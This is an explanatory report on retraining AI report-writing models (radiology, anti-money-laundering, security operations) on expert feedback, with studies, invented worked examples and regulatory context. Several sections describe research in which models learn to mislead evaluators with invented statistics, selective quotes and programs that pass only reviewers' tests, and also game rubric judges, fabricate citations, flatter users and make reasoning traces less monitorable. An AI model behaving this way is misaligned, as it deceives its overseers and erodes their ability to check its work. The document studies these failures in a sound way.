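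Explanations may not remove the bias. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays saw the AI's decision and a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced it. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). On the figures for all participants, the feedback would raise average accuracy as long as the AI was wrong in fewer than about three-quarters of cases. But a review is meant to catch the AI's mistakes, and people can get worse at that even as their average accuracy rises.

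None of these experiments gave readers a written reasoning trace. Fluent reasoning could make a wrong suggestion more persuasive or expose the mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether generative models worsen the bias. Time pressure on signatories could also affect the result.

### Changing the input

A more direct way to check a trace is to change something it mentions and run the model again. If a finding came from the image, removing the image should remove the finding or at least make the model less certain. In *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026), models answering yes-or-no questions still gave their chosen answer an average probability of about 0.79 when they received no image or a black one. The average was 0.90 when they received a random image from another case.

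The change can also be limited to one part of the image. The method in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds the region that should support each phrase, disrupts only that region and asks the model the same question again. It needs no reference report, so a hospital could use such a method on new cases. But it depends on a second model to find the right region, and that model can make mistakes.

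Afolabi and colleagues applied the idea to text. They required each step of a model's explanation to quote a passage from the exam question, then blacked out one quoted passage at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. They interpret this as a sign that many of the stated reasons had little influence on the answer.

The result could also mean that the remaining text implied the removed fact. As *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out, removing one step can't distinguish such a fact from an unnecessary one. For example, a patient's silver hair and recurrent infections may each be enough to suggest the same syndrome, so removing only one of them changes nothing.

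Overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points for all three models after the removals. Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals improved predictions more often than they harmed them, but this is misleading. They compare the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, and GPT-5 had only eight wrong answers before the removals.

### Changing a step

Researchers can also leave the input alone and edit the trace. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, did this with two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, using questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans. Their procedure has four main steps:

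1. The model answers a question and writes its reasoning.
2. Another model changes one clinical detail, such as left to right or present to absent, and states what answer the edited reasoning implies.
3. The researchers keep edits that change exactly one detail and imply a different answer.
4. The medical model receives the edited reasoning and answers again.

Checking for the implied answer is stricter than checking for any change, because an unstable model might change its answer at random. In a control test, rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning altered only 1.7% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 2.8% of MedGemma's.

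Both models gave the answer implied by the edited reasoning more often when the researchers inserted it as text the model had already written than when they put it in the prompt as evidence. The rate was 73.5% rather than 33.3% for LLaVA-Med, and 61.6% rather than 55.9% for MedGemma. Inserting the reasoning as the model's own text is closer to how a trace normally works, so a test that only puts it in the prompt could underestimate the trace's influence.

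Both models' answers changed to match an edited trace least often when the edit changed the side, such as from left to right. So when a trace gives the correct side, a radiologist has less reason to assume that the answer depends on that detail than on others.

A high score on this test means that a model's answer depended on its reasoning, but also that a false step could lead it to a false conclusion. The image stayed the same, so a model that followed the edited reasoning often accepted a statement that the image contradicted.

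### Testing step 3

The same methods can show whether step 3 of the invented case affects the model's advice, as long as the edited step implies different advice. Suppose the department doesn't scan nodules that have stayed the same size for two years. The team can change step 3 to say that the nodule already measured 14 mm on the earlier film, delete everything after it and let the model continue. Correcting the step to say that the earlier film shows an 8 mm nodule would be a poor test, because a growing nodule also calls for a CT scan.

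In a separate test, the team restores the original prompt and replaces the earlier film with one that clearly shows a 14 mm nodule in the same place. The model then writes a new trace from the beginning. A model's output can vary from run to run, so the team repeats each condition 20 times. The table shows invented results for two models.

| What the team changes | Model G recommends CT | Model H recommends CT |
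|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| The wording of step 3, but not its meaning | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Step 3, which now gives an earlier size of 14 mm | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| The earlier film, which now clearly shows a 14 mm nodule | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Model G's advice barely depends on step 3. It may recommend a scan because of the nodule's current size and the patient's smoking, which both appear elsewhere in the trace. Training it to write a better step 3 could raise its ratings without making its advice more accurate.

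Model H's advice follows step 3, but changing the film has almost no effect. If its new traces still state that the earlier film shows no nodule, the problem is how it reads that film. Expert feedback on step 3 could do more good here, because a correct comparison would probably change the report.

One case can't establish how either model usually behaves, so the team would need to repeat the test on many patients. A radiologist would choose the replacement films and decide beforehand how each one should affect the report. The team can edit step 3 only if it can see and alter the model's raw trace. A hospital that uses a closed model can still replace the earlier film and check whether the report changes.

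## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy its reviewers

Correcting step 3 of the invented trace should help a model whose advice follows that step. But the model may also find ways to get high scores from a reward model, or from the experts themselves, without improving its reports.

### Choosing the best of many drafts

Over-optimisation is easiest to see when a reward model picks one draft from thousands, because the winner may be one that it badly overrates.

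Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human raters and treated its score as true quality. Smaller reward models learned from its comparisons of pairs of texts, then chose among new drafts. True quality followed the formula

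true quality = d(a − bd)

Quality here means the improvement over an average draft. The constant a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down. The distance d is the square root of the divergence, a measure of how far the chosen drafts differ from what the original model usually writes. For the best of n drafts,

divergence = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n

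The table uses invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| Drafts per case (n) | Divergence | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 6.60 | 2.57 | 0.92 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Quality peaks where d = a ÷ 2b, which is 2 in this example, or about 150 drafts. The Mayo Clinic's reward model chose each note from 2,000 drafts, and at that number, quality in this example is 8% below the peak. Nobody has measured a and b for that reward model, so it may not have passed its own peak. Sixteen drafts give 90% of the peak quality with about a tenth of the computation needed for 150.

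Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the best-fitting formula was d(a − b ln d), which also rises and then falls.

Gao and colleagues show that with ordinary random noise in the score, true quality would rise more slowly than the score, but it would still rise. Its fall therefore suggests that the reward model misjudges unusual drafts in particular. For example, if the longer traces in its training data were usually better, the reward model may have learned that length is good. Choosing the highest-scoring of thousands of drafts would then pick traces far longer than any it learned from.

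### What more ratings can buy

In these experiments, larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality fell more slowly. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. That minimum would rule out many hospital projects, although these models were from the GPT-3 generation and newer ones may learn from fewer comparisons.

Both DPO and GRPO penalise a model for drifting from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that such a penalty worked much like stopping the training early and didn't raise the best quality the model could reach, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Collecting fresh ratings as the model changes is more promising. Under Gao and colleagues' simplifying assumptions, the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four.

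Over-optimisation also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality. Correcting for answer length didn't eliminate it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the number of comparisons limits the gain:

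largest gain ∝ √(the smaller of ln M and K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, further optimisation gains nothing more from the ratings and may do harm. Adding more ratings of the same kind helps little, because going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the square root of ln M by only about 40%.

The formula fitted well when reward models learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and it still fitted when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. As in the earlier work, a large reward model supplied the "true" scores. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this setup leaves out a second source of error, which is that human raters may choose an answer that only appears to be what they want.

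### When the reviewers are misled

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested that second source of error with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a reward that stands in for people's approval.

In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. One version of the reward came from people who had rated such arguments without a time limit. The other came from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. In the programming task, a second model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because their evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

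The evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. On the reading task, 35 freelancers (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) had three minutes per answer. On the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
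|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed ratings | 6.0 | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers, although the models hardly improved at the tasks. The last column gives the false positive rate for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. It rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading with the untimed ratings and by 18.3 points on programming. The evaluators used the full three minutes on reading both times and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they hadn't become lazier.

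After training, the reading model supported wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. Programs written after training were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests. Before training, the model's faulty program for one problem passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the evaluator's first test. After training, its faulty program for the same problem passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test its evaluator wrote.

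When the reward measured true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled evaluators far less often. The flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, seems to have caused the misleading behavior. The researchers also tried an automatic detector that works almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on their own programming model.

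### Whether experts are harder to mislead

The time limit probably explains part of the result. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so an evaluator with three minutes had to rely on the model's argument. A signatory with a full worklist is in much the same position, but a radiologist with time to open both films doesn't have to rely on that argument.

Careful labelling did not prevent models from misleading evaluators. The model whose reward came from untimed ratings did so about as much as the one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' expertise, so their figures can't be applied directly to radiologists or bank investigators. Expertise probably gives only partial protection, as it did in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

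*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons in which more than 736 clinicians chose between chatbots' answers and also rated the answers for accuracy and harmlessness. Differences in length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than differences in accuracy and harmlessness did. In many comparisons, clinicians chose an answer they had rated no higher on safety than the other one.

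This finding is a good reason to collect safety ratings separately from preferences. It is weaker evidence that clinicians choose answers for their presentation, because clarity and completeness are real merits in a medical answer, and a clinician who finds two answers equally safe has to choose on other grounds. The models also answered different sets of cases, so their preference and safety rankings can't be compared with confidence.

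The other study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), tested the influence of citations. 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI's answer, and in only 8 of 23 if at least one seemed to.

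The groups are small, and supportive sources were not assigned at random. Some wrong answers may have been close to right, which would make both the sources and the answer more convincing. Still, the physicians' judgement of the sources helped indicate whether the AI was right. It was right on 92.9% of questions for which most raters found a supportive source and on 65.8% of the others. If a model learned to attach a convincing source to every answer, physicians could no longer use their judgement of the sources to tell which answers were more likely to be right.

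Neither study trained a model on the clinicians' ratings, so neither repeated the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Together they make it plausible that a model trained on professionals' approval could mislead them, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### How models exploit rubrics and model judges

A detailed rubric seems safer than a general request for approval because each criterion is specific. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model against a separate rubric for each question. GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge, marked the answers in some runs, and the stronger gpt-oss-120b marked them in others. Three leading models not used in training served as a reference panel.

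Every 25 updates, the researchers checked the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit and measured how often all three panel members rejected that credit. On medical questions, the rejection rate rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the model trained with the weak judge scored highest at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. The judge's own scores did not reveal this decline, because they were highest at or near the end of training.

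The judges made three kinds of mistake in similar proportions. Suppose a radiologist's criterion requires the report to give the nodule's size on both films. A judge might pass a report that gives only one size (36% of mistakes), pass one that mentions a comparison but no measurements and infer the missing details (35%), or accept a general remark about nodules that grow (29%). A radiologist can make the first mistake less likely by splitting the criterion into two.

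A stronger judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. After the model was trained with the strong judge on medical questions, the panel preferred its answers in 85.8% of cases when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers in 78.4% of cases without it. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

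The rubrics' weights may explain why the trained model's answers became longer and contained more false claims. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 9% depended on whether statements were true or on what the answer should avoid, so a model could earn most of the points by adding material. This is a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with different weights to confirm the cause. Still, it is a reason to include criteria like "makes no false statement about the earlier film" and to give them enough weight to exceed the points for extra content.

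Physicians didn't judge these answers, and might have minded their length less than the panel did. The results of rubric training have sometimes impressed clinicians. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), a model was trained on simulated patients, and its scores also rose on rubrics that a model marked. Clinicians who didn't know which model was which preferred the trained one in 87.6% of cases and the untrained one in 10.3%. Rubric training therefore doesn't always make answers worse, although the clinicians may have missed errors.

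Model judges also have weaknesses that no criterion mentions. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and length among the ways models have won points from them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at every training step, so that the model can't settle on one template that satisfies the whole rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair weak criteria before training starts. Repair seems better suited to missing penalties, because leaving criteria out at random can't penalize a fault that none of them covers.

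### What a reporting model could learn to supply

A model trained on professionals' ratings could learn features that tend to accompany good reports without learning the substance behind them. The wording in the table is invented.

| Feature | In the report on the smoker's X-ray | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline citations | "Guidelines recommend a CT scan", citing a guideline on something else | Lay users reward irrelevant citations; experts are more selective |
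| Confident wording | "The earlier film clearly shows no nodule" | Documented for raters in general, not for professional reports |
| Agreement with the reviewer's known view | "As the referring doctor suspected, the nodule is new" | Documented in medical questions; the role of ratings is less certain |
| Safe hedging | "Please correlate with the clinical picture" | Plausible, with some evidence against it |
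| The style of reference reports | The usual length and layout around a wrong finding | Documented for medical image models |

The most evidence is about citations. In *Search Arena* (2025), users of AI search tools favoured answers with more citations, and an irrelevant citation helped an answer almost as much as one that supported its claim (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Experts seem less swayed by the number of citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studied 12,249 choices by 102 researchers, who could open the cited sources. A typical increase in the number of citations (one standard deviation) made an answer 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while a similar increase in their variety made it 1.8 points more likely to win.

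The four model judges in the same study could not open the sources, yet they favoured variety three or four times as strongly as the researchers did. They also disagreed about the number of citations. A hospital that replaces its radiologists' ratings with a model judge's may therefore reward a different citation style from the one its radiologists want.

Training may also lead models to invent sources. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked twelve open models from different stages of training 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The fabrication rate was 4.8% for raw language models and 56.7% after they were trained to be assistants. Asking for citations made the assistants fabricate far more, but did not have that effect on the raw models. A simple preference model that considered only surface features of the citations preferred the assistants'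 answers 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more.

One would expect this pattern if raters had rewarded citations without checking them. But the trained models may instead have been better at following a request for sources, and fabrication did not rise most where Naboulsi had predicted it would. The study concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, because nobody varied the reward during training.

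Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that sounded assertive. In work closer to medicine, *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that most models tend to go along with an opinion in the question, even a wrong one. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that every round of human feedback may add to the pressure to agree, so oversight could worsen the fault it is meant to correct. A hospital can reduce the risk by keeping reviewers' names and opinions out of the material the model sees.

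The evidence on hedging is mixed. Rubrics often give points for disclaimers, and Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that a model can earn those points with standard phrases. One of the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues gave high scores only to replies that stated the chatbot's limits. But in the comparisons that Elhassan and colleagues analysed, refusing to answer or referring the patient onward had almost no effect on clinicians' choices. Whether reviewers reward hedging probably depends on the form they fill in.

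Training can teach a model style rather than accuracy, even when the preferred text is correct. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) examined DPO with a reference answer as the preferred text and a model's own answer as the rejected one. The reference answers were shorter and more structured, and the model learned to copy their length without becoming more accurate. Pairing a faulty trace with a radiologist's correction of it largely avoids this problem.

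### Whether to grade the raw trace

Grading the trace itself raises a further problem. When only the final answer is rewarded, the model has no incentive to make the trace look good, so the trace may include doubts, shortcuts or mistakes that the model would leave out of a finished report. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), researchers from several AI companies and institutes warn that rewarding the trace directly may make it a poorer guide to how the model reaches its decisions. Some developers therefore keep raw traces out of the reward.

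Pressure can also reach the trace indirectly. If raters can see the trace while they score the report, it may influence their scores and so the reward. The same parameters produce the trace and the report, so training the model to write reports that please readers may also change the trace. Korbak and colleagues present this as a risk that needs more research. They accept that feedback on reasoning could make models safer, and that a large improvement might justify a small loss of information.

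The case against leaving traces out of training grew stronger in October 2026, when Anwar, Bakker and colleagues reported in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) that a further stage of training can make traces more informative about what a model does. They applied this stage to three models whose traces had become less informative during earlier training. In one model, where training for brevity had caused the loss, the new stage recovered 56% of it on difficult science questions, 42% on a broad exam and 24% on competition mathematics, as scored by a language model, and kept most of the reduction in length. The new stage also made unsafe behaviour easier to predict in models whose traces had not been degraded.

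These results weaken the argument that developers should never train the reasoning trace. They don't show that expert ratings are harmless, because the training directly targeted how much the trace reveals about the output and used no reader's opinion of the trace. Anwar and colleagues see this kind of training stage as an addition to protecting traces from direct grading, and they did not test it on professional reports.

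A hospital's choice depends on how it will use the trace. If radiologists only check the trace's statements against the films, making step 3 true may matter more than preserving what the trace reveals about the model. If the hospital wants to know why the model makes mistakes, it needs some reasoning that the model has not learned to tailor to reviewers. Better ratings would not remove that need, because every step in a trace can be true even if the trace does not reflect how the model reached its conclusion.

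One compromise is to score only a rationale written for readers and leave the raw reasoning trace ungraded. In the invented example, the model would reason freely and then write two or three sentences to accompany its report, including the nodule's size on each film. Radiologists would check those sentences against the films, and training would reward the true ones. Training would still use the expert's correction of the comparison. A hospital with a closed model could collect the same ratings, but could train on them only if the provider allowed it.

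With this option, the model may still learn to write a better justification without comparing the films any more carefully, so the rationale needs criteria about facts and omissions, and the report needs a separate score. Some of the training pressure may also still reach the raw trace, because the same parameters produce both the trace and the rationale. If the hospital can see raw traces, it could ask a few radiologists who don't score the reports to read a sample. If a rationale describes the earlier film in detail but the trace never mentions it, that would be a warning that the model has learned to satisfy its reviewers. Without raw traces, the hospital can still plant errors and check whether signatories catch fewer of them as the model's ratings rise.

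## Running the loop in a professional reporting service

A hospital can collect expert ratings from the radiologists who sign its reports or pay a separate panel to read drafts. The choice affects what the ratings cost, which errors they reveal and how far a developer can trust them.

### Signatories and panels

A signatory has the whole file open and may have spoken to the doctor who ordered the scan. The physicians in the study by Taylor and colleagues could spot the invented aspirin instruction because they had conducted the visit themselves. An outsider who saw only the note would have had little reason to doubt the instruction.

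Signatories have a worklist to finish. Scoring the AI's reasoning trace adds to that work, while approving the report takes one click. They may also be reluctant to record that a report they already signed was wrong.

An independent panel has more time and no stake in the report. In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) sought this independence by giving raters only reports on computer-security alerts from sites the raters weren't directly responsible for. But a panel has to work from the file alone, and it costs more. At $150 an hour, a rating costs $15 if a panel member needs six minutes per draft, and $5 if a signatory who has already studied the films needs two extra minutes to score the steps. For suspicious activity reports, secrecy rules would probably force a bank to recruit the panel from its own staff.

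A service can collect many quick corrections from signatories and also have a panel read a small random sample of reports in full. The sample needs to include reports that signatories approved without changes, because any errors in those reports are ones the signatories missed.

### What edits, approvals and silence reveal

Signatories produce feedback even if nobody asks them for ratings, because the reporting software can log what they do with each draft.

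An edit is the most informative entry in the log. If the radiologist changes "new 14 mm nodule" in a draft to "14 mm nodule, 8 mm two years ago", the log then holds a rejected text and a preferred one, which is the kind of pair DPO trains on. But the false step 3 in the invented case never appears in the report, so the radiologist has nothing to correct and the log doesn't record the error.

The log also doesn't record why someone made an edit. A radiologist may replace "opacity" with "shadow" out of habit, and a model trained on every edit would learn that habit along with the factual corrections. Letting radiologists label each edit with one click, as "factual error", "omission" or "wording", would let the developer separate the two. The length of an edit is a poor substitute for this label, since changing "left" to "right" may matter more than rewriting a paragraph.

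An approval may mean that the draft was right or that the signatory missed a mistake. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error, and signatories catch 80 of these and approve all the sound drafts. The log then holds 920 approvals, of which 20 (2.2%) are for faulty drafts. Although that share is small, those drafts contain the kinds of error that signatories tend to overlook, and a developer who treats approval as a reward would teach the model to make more of them.

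Viewing records can help sort the approvals. If the radiologist signed after eight seconds and never opened the earlier film, the approval is no evidence that the model compared the films correctly. These records are most useful if the hospital doesn't use them to judge staff, who might otherwise open films without looking at them.

Drafts that get neither a rating nor a signature are the hardest to interpret. A radiologist who deletes a draft and dictates a new report has rejected it, but one who ignores an optional rating button may just be busy, so the software should log deletions separately. Developers should treat the other unrated, unsigned drafts as missing data, not as approval, and ask the panel to read some of them.

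### Three systems

Three recent systems each cover part of the loop, but none of their developers reports using professionals' feedback to retrain the model that does the writing.

Co-Investigator AI, which Naik and colleagues designed for suspicious activity reports, saves investigators' changes as they edit. Separate AI agents analyse the transactions, identify the likely crime and draft the narrative. Another agent checks each draft against the transaction data, stored regulations and previously approved reports. If it finds a problem, an investigator reviews the draft, and the system is meant to use the investigator's changes in later drafts.

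Six investigators from a financial technology company rated the drafts from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for the time they could save. Naik and colleagues divided the average ratings by five and reported them as percentages, so a completeness rating of 3.52 became 70% and an efficiency rating of 3.06 became 61%. They conclude that the system saves investigators around 61% of their time, but nobody timed the work. The figure comes from an opinion close to the middle of the scale, and the same conversion would turn the lowest possible rating into a 20% saving.

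The investigators rated drafts and the system's detection tools, not its reasoning. Naik and colleagues did not test whether drafts improved after the system had saved some edits, and they list adaptive learning from feedback as future work. Because the judge compares new drafts with approved reports, an error that one investigator overlooked could become part of the standard for later drafts.

OCBC, a bank in Singapore, has put its system into live use. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, describe how it looks for money mules, people whose accounts receive the proceeds of fraud and pass them on:

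1. A classifier built from decision trees gives each customer a risk score based on 280 measures, such as how much money has recently moved through the account.
2. A method called SHAP calculates how far each measure raised or lowered the score.
3. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, turns the ten most influential measures into a short explanation for the analyst.

Early versions showed analysts charts of the SHAP values. The analysts found these slow to interpret, so the team added the written explanations, which analysts said took less effort to use. Each explanation is a displayed rationale for another model's score, not a reasoning trace. A reviewer can compare it with the SHAP values, which makes it easier to check than most rationales.

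The system ran for a month with three analysts. They confirmed 89% of its alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the bank's older rules. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, which implies that confirmed cases roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269. The classifier and the explanations replaced the old rules together, so the result doesn't show whether the explanations helped. The analysts also saw each customer's score and explanation before giving their verdicts, which may have swayed them.

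Those verdicts go back into the classifier's training data, together with police orders to seize funds. Neither source includes mules whose scores were too low for anyone to investigate. The classifier scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, but analysts can investigate about 100. If they also investigated a few randomly chosen customers with low scores, the bank could estimate how many mules it misses.

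Zhang and colleagues tested the explanations separately on 20 alerts. Evaluators who didn't know which model had written each explanation gave gpt-oss-120b 4.20 out of 5 for factual accuracy but only 2.90 for completeness. Common mistakes across the three models tested included exaggerated SHAP values, some ten times too large. All 20 customers were confirmed mules, so the test can't show whether an explanation would make an innocent customer look guilty.

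One published explanation lists as a warning sign that "the entity has been around" for over 32 years, and suggests that someone may be misusing established accounts. The figure may be the customer's age, which is the classifier's most influential measure. If so, the language model gave a false reason for a correct alert, much like step 3 in the X-ray case. The analyst confirmed the alert, so a log of verdicts would record only a success. Analysts can rate the explanations on the same screen they use for alerts, and the bank uses these ratings to monitor quality. The paper doesn't describe training the language model on them.

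Okada and colleagues built MESSALA to review reports from security operations centres, which watch organisations' networks for attacks and report on suspicious alerts. MESSALA doesn't write the reports itself. To learn what makes a good report, the researchers read 13 guidelines and interviewed 15 practitioners. One practitioner complained that reports often just list the addresses that communicated, without explaining what those machines do. The researchers used what they learned to make a checklist, which includes whether the report gives evidence for each observation.

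For each checklist item, a language model first scores the report using a simple prompt. It then uses a second prompt to break the item into checks specific to that report. For instance, if the report attributes an alert to maintenance work, the model checks whether the times match. The system then combines the two assessments into a score from 1 to 5 and a comment.

The researchers compared these scores with experts' scores for 40 real reports and ten that a model had written. The rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.66, depending on the language model. With the best model, GPT-4.1 mini, the simple prompt alone reached 0.65, so the extra steps hardly changed the ranking. But they reduced the typical difference from the experts' scores from 1.24 points to 0.89. This would matter to a service with a fixed pass mark, because the simple prompt tended to give scores that were too high.

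In another test, Okada and colleagues planted defects in 44 reports, for example by keeping a conclusion but removing the reasons for it. MESSALA clearly identified 29 of the defects, partly identified nine and missed six. The simple prompt clearly identified 16 and missed 13. This comes close to testing the reasoning in a report, but it gives no false-alarm rate because every report contained a defect.

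False alarms could be a problem in practice. Three practitioners rated MESSALA's comments much more specific than those from the simple prompt (4.67 against 2.67 out of 5) but slightly less accurate (3.67 against 4.00), and one said that it sometimes overemphasised minor issues. MESSALA costs about four cents and takes just over three minutes per report, while managers at the researchers' own centre spend more than 30 minutes on feedback. Okada and colleagues did not test whether analysts write better reports after reading the comments, and they did not use the scores to train a model.

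### Rules for a model that changes

When a service retrains its model, a regulator may treat the new version as a changed product. In the US, software that analyses medical images directly is still a medical device, as an interviewee points out in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*. The software's manufacturer must generally apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

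A 2022 law created an alternative, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device and, if FDA authorises the plan, make the changes in it without applying again. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), FDA asks for three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. FDA kept these parts when it reissued the guidance in August 2025. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer has to follow its plan once FDA has authorised it.

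In the 2024 text, FDA recommends that such a plan contain a limited number of specific changes, each linked to a test with pass criteria that the manufacturer sets in advance. "Learning from radiologists' edits" would be too vague, but a manufacturer might plan to retrain the model every three months so that it compares successive films more accurately, and to release each version only if its error rate stays below a stated limit.

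The plan should also specify whether software makes the changes automatically or a person reviews them first, and whether every hospital gets the same version. A model tuned to one hospital's edits would be a local adaptation, so the manufacturer would have to explain which local conditions justify it. If a version fails its test, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Releasing it anyway could lead FDA to seize the device or seek a court order.

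It is still unclear how these plans will work for models that write reports. The FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026, but the Congressional Research Service found no sign that any of them used generative AI. Two tools that draft chest X-ray reports, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, received breakthrough designation in 2026. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, this status is meant to help with development and review but does not authorise marketing.

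In August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the paper notes that such a device can change through its prompts, the sources it searches, its safety filters or its model. A manufacturer that rewrites a prompt in response to edits may therefore have changed the product without retraining the model. FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards, which would make a hospital's own checks more important. In October, US and UK officials were still working on suitable rules, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

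Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If a model keeps learning, changes that the provider set out in advance and documented for the first conformity assessment don't require a new assessment.

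These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as many medical devices. A system like OCBC's probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway, because the Act's high-risk entry on credit scoring exempts AI used to detect financial fraud.

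Under either set of rules, a service should keep a record of each report that includes the model and prompt versions, the draft, any rationale the signatory saw, the signed text, and whether the developer used any of this for training. Without these records, nobody could trace a harmful error to the update that caused it or remove a faulty label from the training data.

### Checks on a retrained model

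The developer should reserve some radiologists for evaluation and never train the model on their ratings. A model trained on one group's ratings may learn that group's habits, such as a preference for short impressions, so the group's later approval is weak evidence of improvement. If approval rises by 12 points among the radiologists whose ratings trained the model but by only 2 points among the reserved radiologists, most of the apparent gain probably reflects the first group's taste. The developer must also keep the reserved radiologists' everyday edits out of training, or the model will learn their habits too.

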